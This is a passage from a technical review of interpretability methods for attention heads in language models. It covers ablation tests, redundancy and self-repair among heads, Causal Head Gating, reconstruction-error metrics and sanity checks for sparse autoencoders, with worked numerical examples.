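Other tests in the paper suggest that the heads do more than non-literal retrieval. In five of the six models, ablating them also hurt ordinary retrieval, where the answer appears word for word, though less than it hurt non-literal retrieval. On Qwen3-8B, ablation lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking objects through a story. Ablating random heads kept accuracy within 0.05 of normal in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

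Gema and colleagues report no perplexity or other measure of fluency. A ROUGE-L of zero could mean that the model named the wrong person or that it stopped writing usable answers to long prompts. The model performed normally on short questions, so a complete breakdown is unlikely, but a few printed examples would have shown which explanation was right.

#### Missing baselines

The ablation curves compare the full method with random heads, two versions of one older detector, and the attention-only variant. Four other comparisons would help show how good the method is.

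- **A plain Logit Lens ranking.** This would score heads by their total contribution to the answer's logit, without subtracting the rest of the text, and so show whether the subtraction helps.
- **A linear probe for each head.** The probe could predict whether the text contains the needle.
- **A ranking by single-head ablation or patching.** This would show how much of the achievable damage the method finds.
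- **Layer-matched random heads.** The random heads came from the whole model. In Qwen3-8B, the method's highest scores lie in layers 29 to 34 of 36, so depth could explain some of the difference.

The paper also discusses two more recent attention-based detectors, HeadKV and CompressKV, but only in theory. The best rival's 0.292 is therefore the best result among the few rivals tested.

Gema and colleagues computed a patching ranking for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. It shared only 2 of its top 10 heads with their own ranking on Qwen3-8B, and 3 on Gemma-3-12B. They did not ablate the top patching heads as a group, so the low overlap does not show which ranking is better.

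Some of the disagreement on Gemma-3-12B concerns heads in layer 0, which Logit-Contribution Scoring ranks highly and patching does not. Gema and colleagues offer two explanations but cannot choose between them. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, which would make their high scores an artefact of measuring only direct effects. Or other heads may do the same work in parallel, so changing one head at a time has little effect. Ablating the layer-0 heads together, without the rest of the top 50, would help to decide, because a large drop would favour the second explanation.

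## Redundancy in explanations and among heads

Papers on attention heads use "redundancy" in two senses. Basile and colleagues call the Logit Lens's token lists redundant because one list can contain several forms of the same word. In the same paper, they suggest that LLaVA-NeXT-7B has redundant heads for recognising textures, since flipping 16 of them barely hurt its accuracy. A researcher can fix a repetitive list by editing it, because the fault is in the description. Redundant heads are a property of the model, and they can make an ablation test give misleading results about which heads matter.

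### Repetition in a token list

For head 20 of layer 24 in Mistral-7B, the pooled Logit Lens lists American, Americans, California, America and American again. The two instances of American are probably different tokens, one with a leading space and one without. SOMP lists British, American, European, German and English.

Dividing the number of distinct word stems by the number of tokens listed gives a simple measure of repetition. If American, Americans and America count as one stem, the Logit Lens list has 2 stems in 5 tokens and scores 0.4, while the SOMP list scores 1.0. The table applies the same measure to all four heads for which Basile and colleagues print both lists. Words that differ only in capitalization count as the same stem, as do "Oct" and "October".

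| Head and label | Logit Lens list | Score | SOMP list | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.27, "Politics" | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet | 0.8 | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | 1.0 |
| 24.20, "Nationality" | American, Americans, California, America, American | 0.4 | British, American, European, German, English | 1.0 |
| 25.14, "Months" | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February | 0.8 | December, July, April, October, February | 1.0 |
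| 30.28, "Numbers" | 8, u, u, n, 9 | 0.8 | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 1.0 |

The averages are 0.7 and 1.0, but "Nationality" accounts for half of the difference. The score also depends on the rule for stems. A rule that removed only plural endings would treat "America" and "American" as different and raise the score of 0.4 to 0.6.

Counting stems misses words that are related in meaning but not in spelling, such as "vaccine" and "pandemic". An alternative is the mean cosine similarity between the unembedding rows of the $m$ listed tokens:

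$$\frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{u_i^\top u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}.$$

In the earlier three-dimensional example, the rows for "France" and "French" have a similarity of 0.8, and the row for "Japan" is at right angles to both. A list containing all three words gets a score of 0.27, and a list containing only "France" and "Japan" gets 0. In a real model, the rows often share a common component, so subtracting the average row first is safer.

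SOMP does well on either measure because it removes what each picked token explains, leaving little for a near-duplicate to match. If the row for "Americans" has a similarity of 0.9 to the row for "American", only 44 per cent of its length points in a new direction. The Logit Lens could also get a perfect stem score by going further down its ranking and skipping any word whose stem is already listed. The list would be easier to read but would not describe the head more accurately.

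Five words drawn at random from a dictionary would usually score 1.0 as well. A varied list can even be less accurate than a repetitive one. Suppose a head writes almost nothing but "American", and the next four tokens each explain very little of its output. SOMP's five distinct words would then misleadingly suggest a general nationality head.

The two lists for head 24.20 suggest different labels, "Nationality" and "the United States". "German" could also be on SOMP's list because the head lowers that word's score. Running the head on questions about Germany and Britain, and checking which nationalities it promotes, would help to decide between the labels, which the repetition scores cannot do.

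### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known case of redundant heads comes from the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 Small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ablated the three name mover heads they had found, all at once, to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference between the two names fell by only 5 per cent.

Wang and colleagues then searched for the heads that now had the largest direct influence on the answer, and called the top eight "backup name movers". Four closely resembled the original name movers. The other four resembled them less, and two of those copied both names equally. They guessed that the backups arose from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so could favor models with backup heads.

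McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so the behaviour does not require dropout. They ablated whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. When they ablated middle layers, later parts of the model made up for about 70 per cent of the resulting drop in the top token's logit. Some of this recovery came from another attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit but lowered it less after the ablation.

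Both studies used narrow tasks, and one removed entire layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount it adds to that logit itself:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

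If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete, varied widely from token to token, and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

#### Repair without a backup

Some self-repair involves no other head or MLP. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else reacts, the change is

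$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2 per cent change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's effect.

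Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They recommend either holding the divisor fixed during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the residual stream's length most. Accuracy is a further check, because rescaling at the last step multiplies all the logits by the same factor and so cannot change which token has the highest logit.

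Repair can also come from a component that suppresses the answer less than usual. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in the John-and-Mary task to two heads that normally lower the score of the right name. When the name movers are ablated, these two heads attend less to the name and suppress it less, whereas the backup heads attend more to the name and raise its score. A small drop after ablation therefore does not by itself show that another head has taken over the ablated head's function.

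It is still unclear why models repair themselves. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many heads can do the same task, and that the first one to do it signals to later heads that the task is complete. This would fit their observation that backup name movers copy names on ordinary text even without ablation. But they also noticed that induction heads do not seem to benefit from self-repair.

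They expect self-repair to do limited harm to the search for circuits, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate of their importance leaves them near the top. Self-repair can affect a comparison of top-k sets more, because two heads near the cut-off can swap places if the model compensates almost completely for the loss of one and hardly at all for the loss of the other.

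### Testing heads together

Suppose ablating head A lowers accuracy by 0.05, ablating head B lowers it by 0.05, and ablating both lowers it by 0.60. Let $D$ be the drop in accuracy. The interaction between the heads is the part of the joint drop that the separate drops do not predict:

$$I(A,B) = D(\{A,B\}) - D(\{A\}) - D(\{B\}) = 0.60 - 0.05 - 0.05 = 0.50.$$

Single-head scores miss this 0.50.

A positive interaction suggests that the heads can replace each other, and an interaction of zero suggests that they contribute separately. The interaction is negative if the heads work in sequence, because removing either one does as much damage as removing both. For example, if removing A, B or both lowers the score by 0.60, the interaction is 0.60 − (0.60 + 0.60) = −0.60.

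Accuracy can show a positive interaction even when neither head compensates for the other. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.5 logits and each head contributes 1. Removing one head leaves a lead of 0.5, so the answer is still right, but removing both leaves −0.5, so the answer is wrong. Accuracy drops only when both heads are removed, while the logit difference falls by 1 for each head removed. Computing the interaction on both measures distinguishes this case from real compensation, apart from the rescaling effect described above.

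Testing every pair in a top-k set takes little compute, since 8 heads form only 28 pairs. But pairwise tests can miss redundancy in larger groups. If any one of three heads is enough to perform a task, removing one or two of them has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero, and performance drops only when all three are removed. It is worth also ablating the whole set and comparing the result with the sum of the single-head effects.

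#### Looking for backups after removing the main heads

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, offer a way to find backups outside the chosen set. They ablate a known set of heads $S$, then measure how much more each remaining head $u$ matters than it did before:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u),$$

where $E$ is the size of the change in the model's output when $u$ is ablated. A head that always matters scores about zero, and so does one that never matters. For 1,024 heads and a set of 8, this takes 2,034 forward passes per prompt.

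On the John-and-Mary task, they removed the three name movers and looked for the eight backups among the other 141 heads. Their score identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.941. Ordinary single-head ablation scored 0.603, not far above chance (0.5), and measuring each head only after the removal scored 0.758. When they instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, chosen so that removing them did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

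The test somewhat favours Gong and colleagues' method, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by measuring heads after removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues also checked whether the backups produce the repair. With the name movers removed, they held the backups' outputs at their normal values, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Their score agreed with repair measured this way in 11 of 12 tests covering four groups of heads, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12. The method is good for listing candidates, which then need testing together.

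They also prove that a backup head can have the same outputs, gradients and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant head while the main heads are working. SOMP, the Logit Lens and single-head ablation can all miss such a head, however many prompts the researcher uses. A method that reads the weights, such as MAPS, has a better chance of finding it because it does not need the head to be active.

### Overlap between selected sets

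If two methods each select $k$ heads and share $m$ of them, their Jaccard index is

$$J = \frac{m}{2k - m}.$$

Two sets of 16 heads that share 8 have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, which sounds low given that half of each set is shared. Two random sets of 16 from 1,024 heads would share 0.25 heads on average and score about 0.01. The top-ten lists from Logit-Contribution Scoring and activation patching score 0.11 on one model and 0.18 on the other.

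The measure works well for comparing concepts under a single method. Basile and colleagues computed it for the top 16 heads that SOMP chose for each image dataset. The two digit datasets shared many heads, as did the two datasets of pictures taken from above. This is consistent with the flipping results, where flipping the heads chosen for one dataset did more damage on related datasets than on unrelated ones.

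A low Jaccard index between methods is harder to interpret. In the example with heads A and B, one method might select A and the other B. Their overlap would be zero, although both had found a head that can perform the task.

### Causal Head Gating

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that this can happen on a large scale. Its method scores all heads jointly by learning how far each one can be turned down.

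Each head gets a gate $G$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its output just before $W_O$. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. Training adjusts only the gates, so that the model predicts the target text as well as possible. The method needs no altered prompts, and the target can be a long worked solution. Training takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters.

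Gates trained in this way are ambiguous. A gate near 1 might belong to a head that the task needs, or to one that makes no difference and so never gave training a reason to move it. To tell them apart, Nam and colleagues add a small push to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{heads}} \sigma^{-1}(G),$$

where $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped so that the push never outweighs the task. They first train the gates with $\lambda = 0$. From that shared starting point they run two more fits, one with a positive $\lambda$ that pushes every gate towards 1, giving $G^+$, and one with a negative $\lambda$ that pushes every gate towards 0, giving $G^-$. A head that the task needs stays on in both fits, a harmful head stays off in both, and an irrelevant head follows the push.

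| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ | 0.95 and 0.90 give 0.90 |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ | 0.10 and 0.05 give 0.90 |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ | 0.90 and 0.05 give 0.86 |

(The paper's text also gives the last score as $G^- \times (1 - G^+)$, which must be a slip, since it would be close to zero for an irrelevant head.)

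Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, common-sense questions and syntax, with 10 random seeds for each combination. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as facilitating, 25.6 per cent of heads in a typical run were facilitating for syntax, 27.4 per cent for common sense and 52.6 per cent for mathematics.

As the scores predicted, removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct text, removing interfering heads raised it, and removing irrelevant heads changed it little. This test used the gated model that had just been trained, so it confirms the fit more than the heads' roles in the unaltered model. Activation patching on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct provides better support. The heads it identified in several word and pattern tasks had much higher facilitation scores than the rest when each head's score was its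 highest from 10 or 20 runs.

#### How roles changed between seeds

Heads often changed roles when only the random seed changed. Across all tasks, 84.0 per cent of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one seed. The table gives the percentage of heads with each role, as a range over the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in every seed | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every seed | Interfering in at least one |
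|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5 | 67.9–72.8 | 0.0–0.2 | 51.3–59.2 |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7 | 56.6–75.4 | 0.0–0.6 | 22.2–55.7 |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3 | 74.4–81.1 | 0.1–1.3 | 13.8–47.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, like the running example. For syntax, about 14 of them were facilitating with every seed, and about 700 were facilitating with at least one.

Redundant heads would produce this pattern. If heads A and B are redundant, the fit that pushes gates towards 0 can switch off either one with little effect on performance, but the other then becomes essential. If A is switched off first, A counts as irrelevant and B as facilitating, and another seed can reverse the two. Each head then counts as facilitating in at least one seed but not in all of them. Nam and colleagues therefore conclude that the models contain several small groups of heads, with little overlap between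 groups, that can each do the task.

The 84 per cent figure needs some care because the share of heads with a role in at least one seed grows with the number of seeds. If every head had an independent 25.6 per cent chance of being facilitating for syntax in each run, about 95 per cent would be facilitating at least once in ten runs and practically none in all ten. If the roles were fixed, both figures would be 25.6 per cent. The observed figures, about 70 and 1 per cent, lie between these extremes. Some of the variation may also come from the training, since a gate near 0.5 can change its label without much changing in the model.

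A top-k set from one run may contain only one head from each redundant pair, and ablating that head alone would reduce the model's performance only slightly. A comparison should therefore use scores averaged over several seeds.

#### Separating two ways of posing a task

A variant trains one set of gates to keep performance on one version of a task and destroy it on another. Nam and colleagues used six word tasks, such as giving a country's capital, and posed each with either ten examples or a written instruction. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth.

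When the sixth task was forming plurals, gates trained to keep the examples and forget the instructions lowered accuracy from 98 to 92 per cent with examples and from 98 per cent to zero with instructions. Gates trained to do the opposite lowered accuracy to zero with examples, as intended, but also lowered it from 98 to 21 per cent with instructions. The two abilities therefore seem to depend on partly different heads, and how cleanly they separate varies by task. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not show what any of the heads compute.

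### When two methods choose different heads

Suppose SOMP and a probe ranking each choose 8 heads for country questions, with none in common. Ablating each set alone and then both together shows how the sets are related. The accuracy drops below are made up.

| Without SOMP's heads | Without the probe's heads | Without both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | The two sets can replace each other |
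| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.55 | The probe found backups for SOMP's heads |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | The sets contribute separately |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | The sets are parts of one chain |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | The model hardly needs the probe's heads |

In the first four rows, both methods have found heads that matter. Only the last row supports concluding that one of them was wrong. Removing both sets removes 16 heads, so the right control is to remove SOMP's 8 heads plus 8 random heads from the same layers as the probe's heads. The fourth row also needs a check that accuracy has not reached its lowest possible value.

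When heads are redundant, the choice of test can also decide which method scores better. Suppose a task requires two jobs, and heads A and B can each do the first, while heads C and D can each do the second. One method picks A and B, and another picks A and C. Removing A and B stops the first job, while removing A and C does almost no harm, so an ablation test favours the first method. If the researcher instead keeps only the chosen heads and removes the other two, A and C can still do both jobs, but A and B can do only one, so this test favours the second method. Running both tests would show that the methods treat duplicates differently.

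Wang and colleagues raised the same problem for circuits. If a model has two parallel circuits for a task, either one reproduces the behaviour, so a good score for one does not show that it is the whole explanation. They therefore also required completeness, meaning that the circuit and the full model should respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. Their own circuit passed when they removed random heads or one whole class of heads at a time. But when they searched for the worst case, they found removals that made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09 logits, or 87 per cent of the model's normal logit difference.

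Different circuits can also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five Pythia models on a simple copying task, using tokens from different frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data. The 75 circuits they found had different connections depending on the band, but connections that appeared only in one band's circuits also improved performance on the others, which is evidence against a separate mechanism for rare tokens. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits.

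To make sure their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components in six models, and in those models the circuits differed in both structure and function.

These were circuits of connections found by one algorithm, so the result is only indirect evidence about heads chosen by different methods. It also gives reason for caution about tests that keep or remove whole heads. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the chosen components, instead of only those the search had selected, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher. A test that keeps whole heads also keeps unselected connections, so two sets of heads may both do well partly because of connections that neither method identified.

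## Reconstruction error and its limits

Ablation tests whether a model needs certain heads, but not whether a description of a head is accurate. If a method describes a head with a few vectors, a researcher can rebuild the head's outputs from those vectors and measure how much is missing. Basile and colleagues and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) both rank heads by the share of variance that SOMP's reconstruction explains. These shares aren't directly comparable across heads, because 0.10 can be a good score for one head while 0.15 is close to chance for another.

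### Explained variance

Let $h_i$ be a head's output on prompt $i$, $\hat h_i$ the reconstruction and $\mu$ the head's average output. The explained variance is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \mu \rVert^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that gives the average output on every prompt scores 0. A reconstruction that does worse than this has a negative score.

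Dividing by $\sum_i \lVert h_i \rVert^2$ instead, without subtracting the average, can give a very different result. In the ablation example, the head's average output has a squared length of 9, but its outputs vary around that average by only 1.

| The reconstruction captures | Average squared error | Score without centring | Score with centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average output | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
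| Only the variation around it | 9 | 0.10 | −8 |

The pseudocode in Basile and colleagues' paper runs SOMP on a head's raw outputs, so the first few tokens it picks may describe the part of the output that never changes. Raw outputs are suitable for testing the claim that a head makes the answer a country. To test whether the head selects the right country, the researcher should subtract the average output before running SOMP. Researchers should report which version they used.

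The score also depends on the number of vectors. On a fixed set of prompts, adding a token with SOMP never lowers the score, because the refit can give the new token a coefficient of zero. Two methods are therefore comparable only at the same number of vectors. For a concept with only ten words, such as the digit names, SOMP uses all ten and has no others to choose from, so the concept will usually score lower than one with 200 words for reasons unrelated to the head.

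Basile and colleagues average each head's output over the whole prompt. This removes the variation within a prompt, so their scores are not comparable with scores computed on single tokens.

Finally, some heads are easier to reconstruct than others. A head may use only a few of the 128 directions available to it. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the head's $i$-th principal component, one common measure of its effective rank is

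$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

A head that spreads its variance evenly over 128 directions has an effective rank of 128. If one direction has 90 per cent of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over the other 127, the effective rank is about 1.2.

### How much random directions explain

In a space of width 4,096, a set of 4,096 independent directions explains everything. Random directions all have the same chance of being useful, so 50 of them explain on average

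$$\frac{50}{4096} \approx 1.2\%$$

of any head's variance, whatever its effective rank.

SOMP does better than this on random directions because it chooses the ones that best fit the head. For a head that writes along a single direction, the best 50 of 32,000 random directions (the size of Mistral-7B's vocabulary) each explain about 12 times as much variance as a typical one. Together they explain about 13 per cent of the head's variance, with a slight overlap because they are all partly aligned with the head's direction. If the head's variance is spread evenly over 128 directions, no random direction fits much better than the rest, and choosing helps far less.

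| Random directions to choose 50 from | Head with effective rank 1 | Head with effective rank 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 32,000 | 13% | 1.8% |

These estimates are for the 50 directions that fit best at the start. SOMP rescores the remaining directions after every step, which would raise the 13 per cent figure a little.

Unlike random directions, real unembedding rows share a common component, and related words have similar rows, so no formula gives the true floor. The researcher has to measure it by drawing perhaps 20 random word lists and running SOMP on each for as many steps as on the country list. Each list should have as many tokens as the country list, and its words should be about as common as country names. This needs no further runs of the model, because the head outputs are already stored.

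A random list is an imperfect control because it may explain more of a head with varied outputs than a list of country names would. Country names resemble each other, so their rows cover a narrower range of directions than the same number of unrelated words. A second control avoids this problem by applying one random rotation to all the country rows. The rotation preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so "France" is still as close to "Spain" as before, but the rows no longer point towards anything the model uses.

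### The best possible score

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the maximum score for 50 directions, because no other set of 50 can explain more of the same outputs than the first 50 principal components, provided that both calculations treat the average in the same way. The maximum is 50/128, or 0.39, for the head with variance spread evenly across 128 directions, and 0.94 for the head with 90 per cent of its variance in one direction. A SOMP score of 0.30 would be close to the best possible for the first head but poor for the second.

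If $F$ is the floor from random word lists and $C$ is the ceiling, then $(E-F)/(C-F)$ gives the position of a score $E$ between them. Rescaling scores this way can reverse a ranking, as with these two made-up heads.

| Head | Country words | Random words | Best 50 directions | Position between floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

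Head A ranks higher on the raw score, but almost any words would explain its output nearly as well as country names do. Reporting all three numbers is better than reporting only the last column, because a head can score close to its floor either by writing nothing related to countries or by writing something that every word list partly captures.

Both limits depend on the sample. With only 51 prompts, 50 principal components reconstruct the centred outputs perfectly, whatever the head does. The number of prompts should be well above 128. A stricter test would choose the tokens and principal components on one set of prompts and compute the scores on another. The ceiling is not a strict limit in that test, but it is still a useful reference.

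### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Explained variance gives every direction equal weight, but some directions affect the model's output more than others. Suppose a head's output has a squared length of 99 in a direction that has no effect on later layers and 1 in the direction that separates "France" from "Japan". A reconstruction that captures only the first direction has an explained variance of 0.99, computed without centring, but loses the part of the head's output that affects the answer.

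A functional test replaces the head's output with the reconstruction while the model runs and measures the change in loss. The usual score is the share of the loss recovered:

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}} - L_{\text{normal}}}{L_{\text{reference}} - L_{\text{normal}}},$$

where the reference is a run with the head ablated. The choice of ablation matters here too. If zero ablation raises the loss by 0.10, mean ablation raises it by 0.03 and the reconstruction raises it by 0.02, the reconstruction recovers 80 per cent of the loss relative to zero ablation but only 33 per cent relative to mean ablation. Most of the 80 per cent came from reproducing the average output.

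For a single head, the denominator (the increase in loss from ablation) is often tiny, partly because of self-repair. If ablation raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.002, a difference of 0.001 changes the head's score from 50 to 100 per cent. Replacing all top-k heads together gives a more stable score. The researcher also has to reconstruct the output separately at each token position, fitting new coefficients for the tokens SOMP chose, because a reconstruction of the prompt's average output cannot replace the output at a particular position.

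The choice of measure matters particularly for SOMP, because least squares leaves a remainder that is orthogonal to every token SOMP picked. The reconstruction therefore makes exactly the same direct contribution to those tokens' logits as the original output, even if it explains 2 per cent of the variance. A test that measured only the direct effect on the chosen country names would give every head a perfect score. The loss over all tokens, or the accuracy of the full answers, can show what the reconstruction lost, including anything that later layers would have used.

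The reverse test is often more informative. It removes the reconstruction, keeps the remainder, and checks whether the model gets worse at country questions but not at others. This tests whether the part of the head's output described by country names matters, whereas ablating the head removes its entire output.

### Methods that reconstruct nothing

A linear probe returns a label, scores based on attention, single-head ablation and patching return a number for each head, and Causal Head Gating returns a gate. None of these methods reconstructs the head's output, so explained variance does not apply to them. Their entries in a results table should read "not applicable" rather than zero, because a zero would suggest a failed reconstruction.

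Reconstruction error is a poor way to evaluate a probe, although a researcher could calculate it by fitting the head's outputs along the probe's direction. A direction can perfectly separate questions about countries from other questions while accounting for a tiny share of the variance in the outputs.

The Logit Lens is a borderline case. Fitting the tokens it returns to the head's outputs by least squares gives a reconstruction score that can be compared with SOMP's at the same number of vectors. However, SOMP selects its tokens to reduce reconstruction error and the Logit Lens does not, so SOMP should score better almost by construction. The comparison can show that SOMP's lists describe the outputs more completely, but it is weak evidence that SOMP finds heads that matter more.

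### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Sparse autoencoders provide the best evidence on whether a high score means a correct description. Their encoder computes how active each feature is in a given activation, and their decoder stores one direction per feature. Unlike SOMP, they learn these directions from the activations.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, each with the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. They counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

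In the more realistic of the two settings, some features were much rarer than others. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. TopK recovered 43 per cent. The rarest features occurred only about three times in a million activations, so missing those is not surprising.

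Differences in feature frequency can't explain poor recovery in the simpler setting, because every feature was equally common. The same three types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, so the problem was solvable. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK does better because it fixes the number of active features for each activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

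This setup is limited because its features occurred independently, unlike concepts in real text. Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. There, a TopK autoencoder with 20 active features explained 89.7% of the variance, and a BatchTopK autoencoder with 100 explained 89.1%. The average similarity between a true feature and its nearest learned direction was 0.644 for the TopK autoencoder and 0.489 for the BatchTopK autoencoder. Methods with nearly identical reconstruction scores can therefore differ clearly in how well they recover the true features.

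### Partly random autoencoders

There is no list of true features for a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder would do if part of it stayed random. They trained a normal autoencoder and three restricted versions on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The first version had random, fixed decoder directions. The second, called "soft-frozen", let the decoder directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a random, fixed encoder.

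The table gives their headline comparison.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained | Partly random version used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 | Frozen decoder |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 | Soft-frozen decoder |

The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model predicts which texts activate a feature, given a written description of that feature. Sparse probing tests whether the single best feature can identify a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

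The comparison is less damaging than it looks. Each row uses the restricted version that did best on that measure, and the soft-frozen decoder is not very random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36 per cent of each direction's squared length free to change in training. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have practically no chance of coming that close to an arbitrary true feature. But a direction that starts at right angles to a feature can move to a similarity of 0.6 with it, which may be enough to be useful.

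With fully fixed random directions, explained variance on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was only 0.43 to 0.58. The trained autoencoder's lead over restricted versions was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, against 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. So explained variance separated trained from partly random autoencoders more reliably than the measures that are supposed to test meaning. The gap above a suitable random baseline is considerably more informative than the raw value of 0.79 or 0.85, which means little by itself.

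Even 0.43 is far above what random directions would give. The autoencoders used about 160 directions at a time in a space of width 2,304, and 160 random directions would explain about 7 per cent on average. The autoencoders do better because they can choose from 73,728 directions separately for every token.

The functional test did not resolve the problem. When Korznikov and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the model, the fully frozen versions produced a modestly higher loss than trained autoencoders. The soft-frozen version matched and sometimes outperformed one older type of trained autoencoder. A reconstruction can therefore preserve the model's behaviour even if its individual directions don't correspond to separate concepts, because the model receives only their sum.

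### Randomly initialised models

A different control leaves the interpretability method alone and randomises the model. If a method gives similar scores on a network that has learned nothing, those scores cannot be evidence of something learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each trained model and of several random versions:

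- the model as it was before its first training step
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices kept

In many settings, explained variance and interpretability scores were similar for trained and random models. Models with redrawn weights came closer to the trained model than the untrained checkpoint did, possibly because their weights had the same overall size as the trained model's. Anyone using random models as a control should therefore match the overall size of their weights to that of the trained model's.

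To check that the scores could be low, Heap and colleagues also ran a version that replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred, so repeated words no longer shared an embedding. Interpretability fell to near chance, and explained variance was often far lower than in the other versions. This suggests that much of what the autoencoders reconstruct in a random model is structure in the text, such as repeated words, which random layers pass on. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. Another is that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which matters more.

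The features did differ, however. Those in random models tended to respond to one token or a handful at every depth, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens and could still be described accurately. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the average scores fail to show what autoencoders learn from trained models, not that the autoencoders learn nothing.

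#### Replies from defenders

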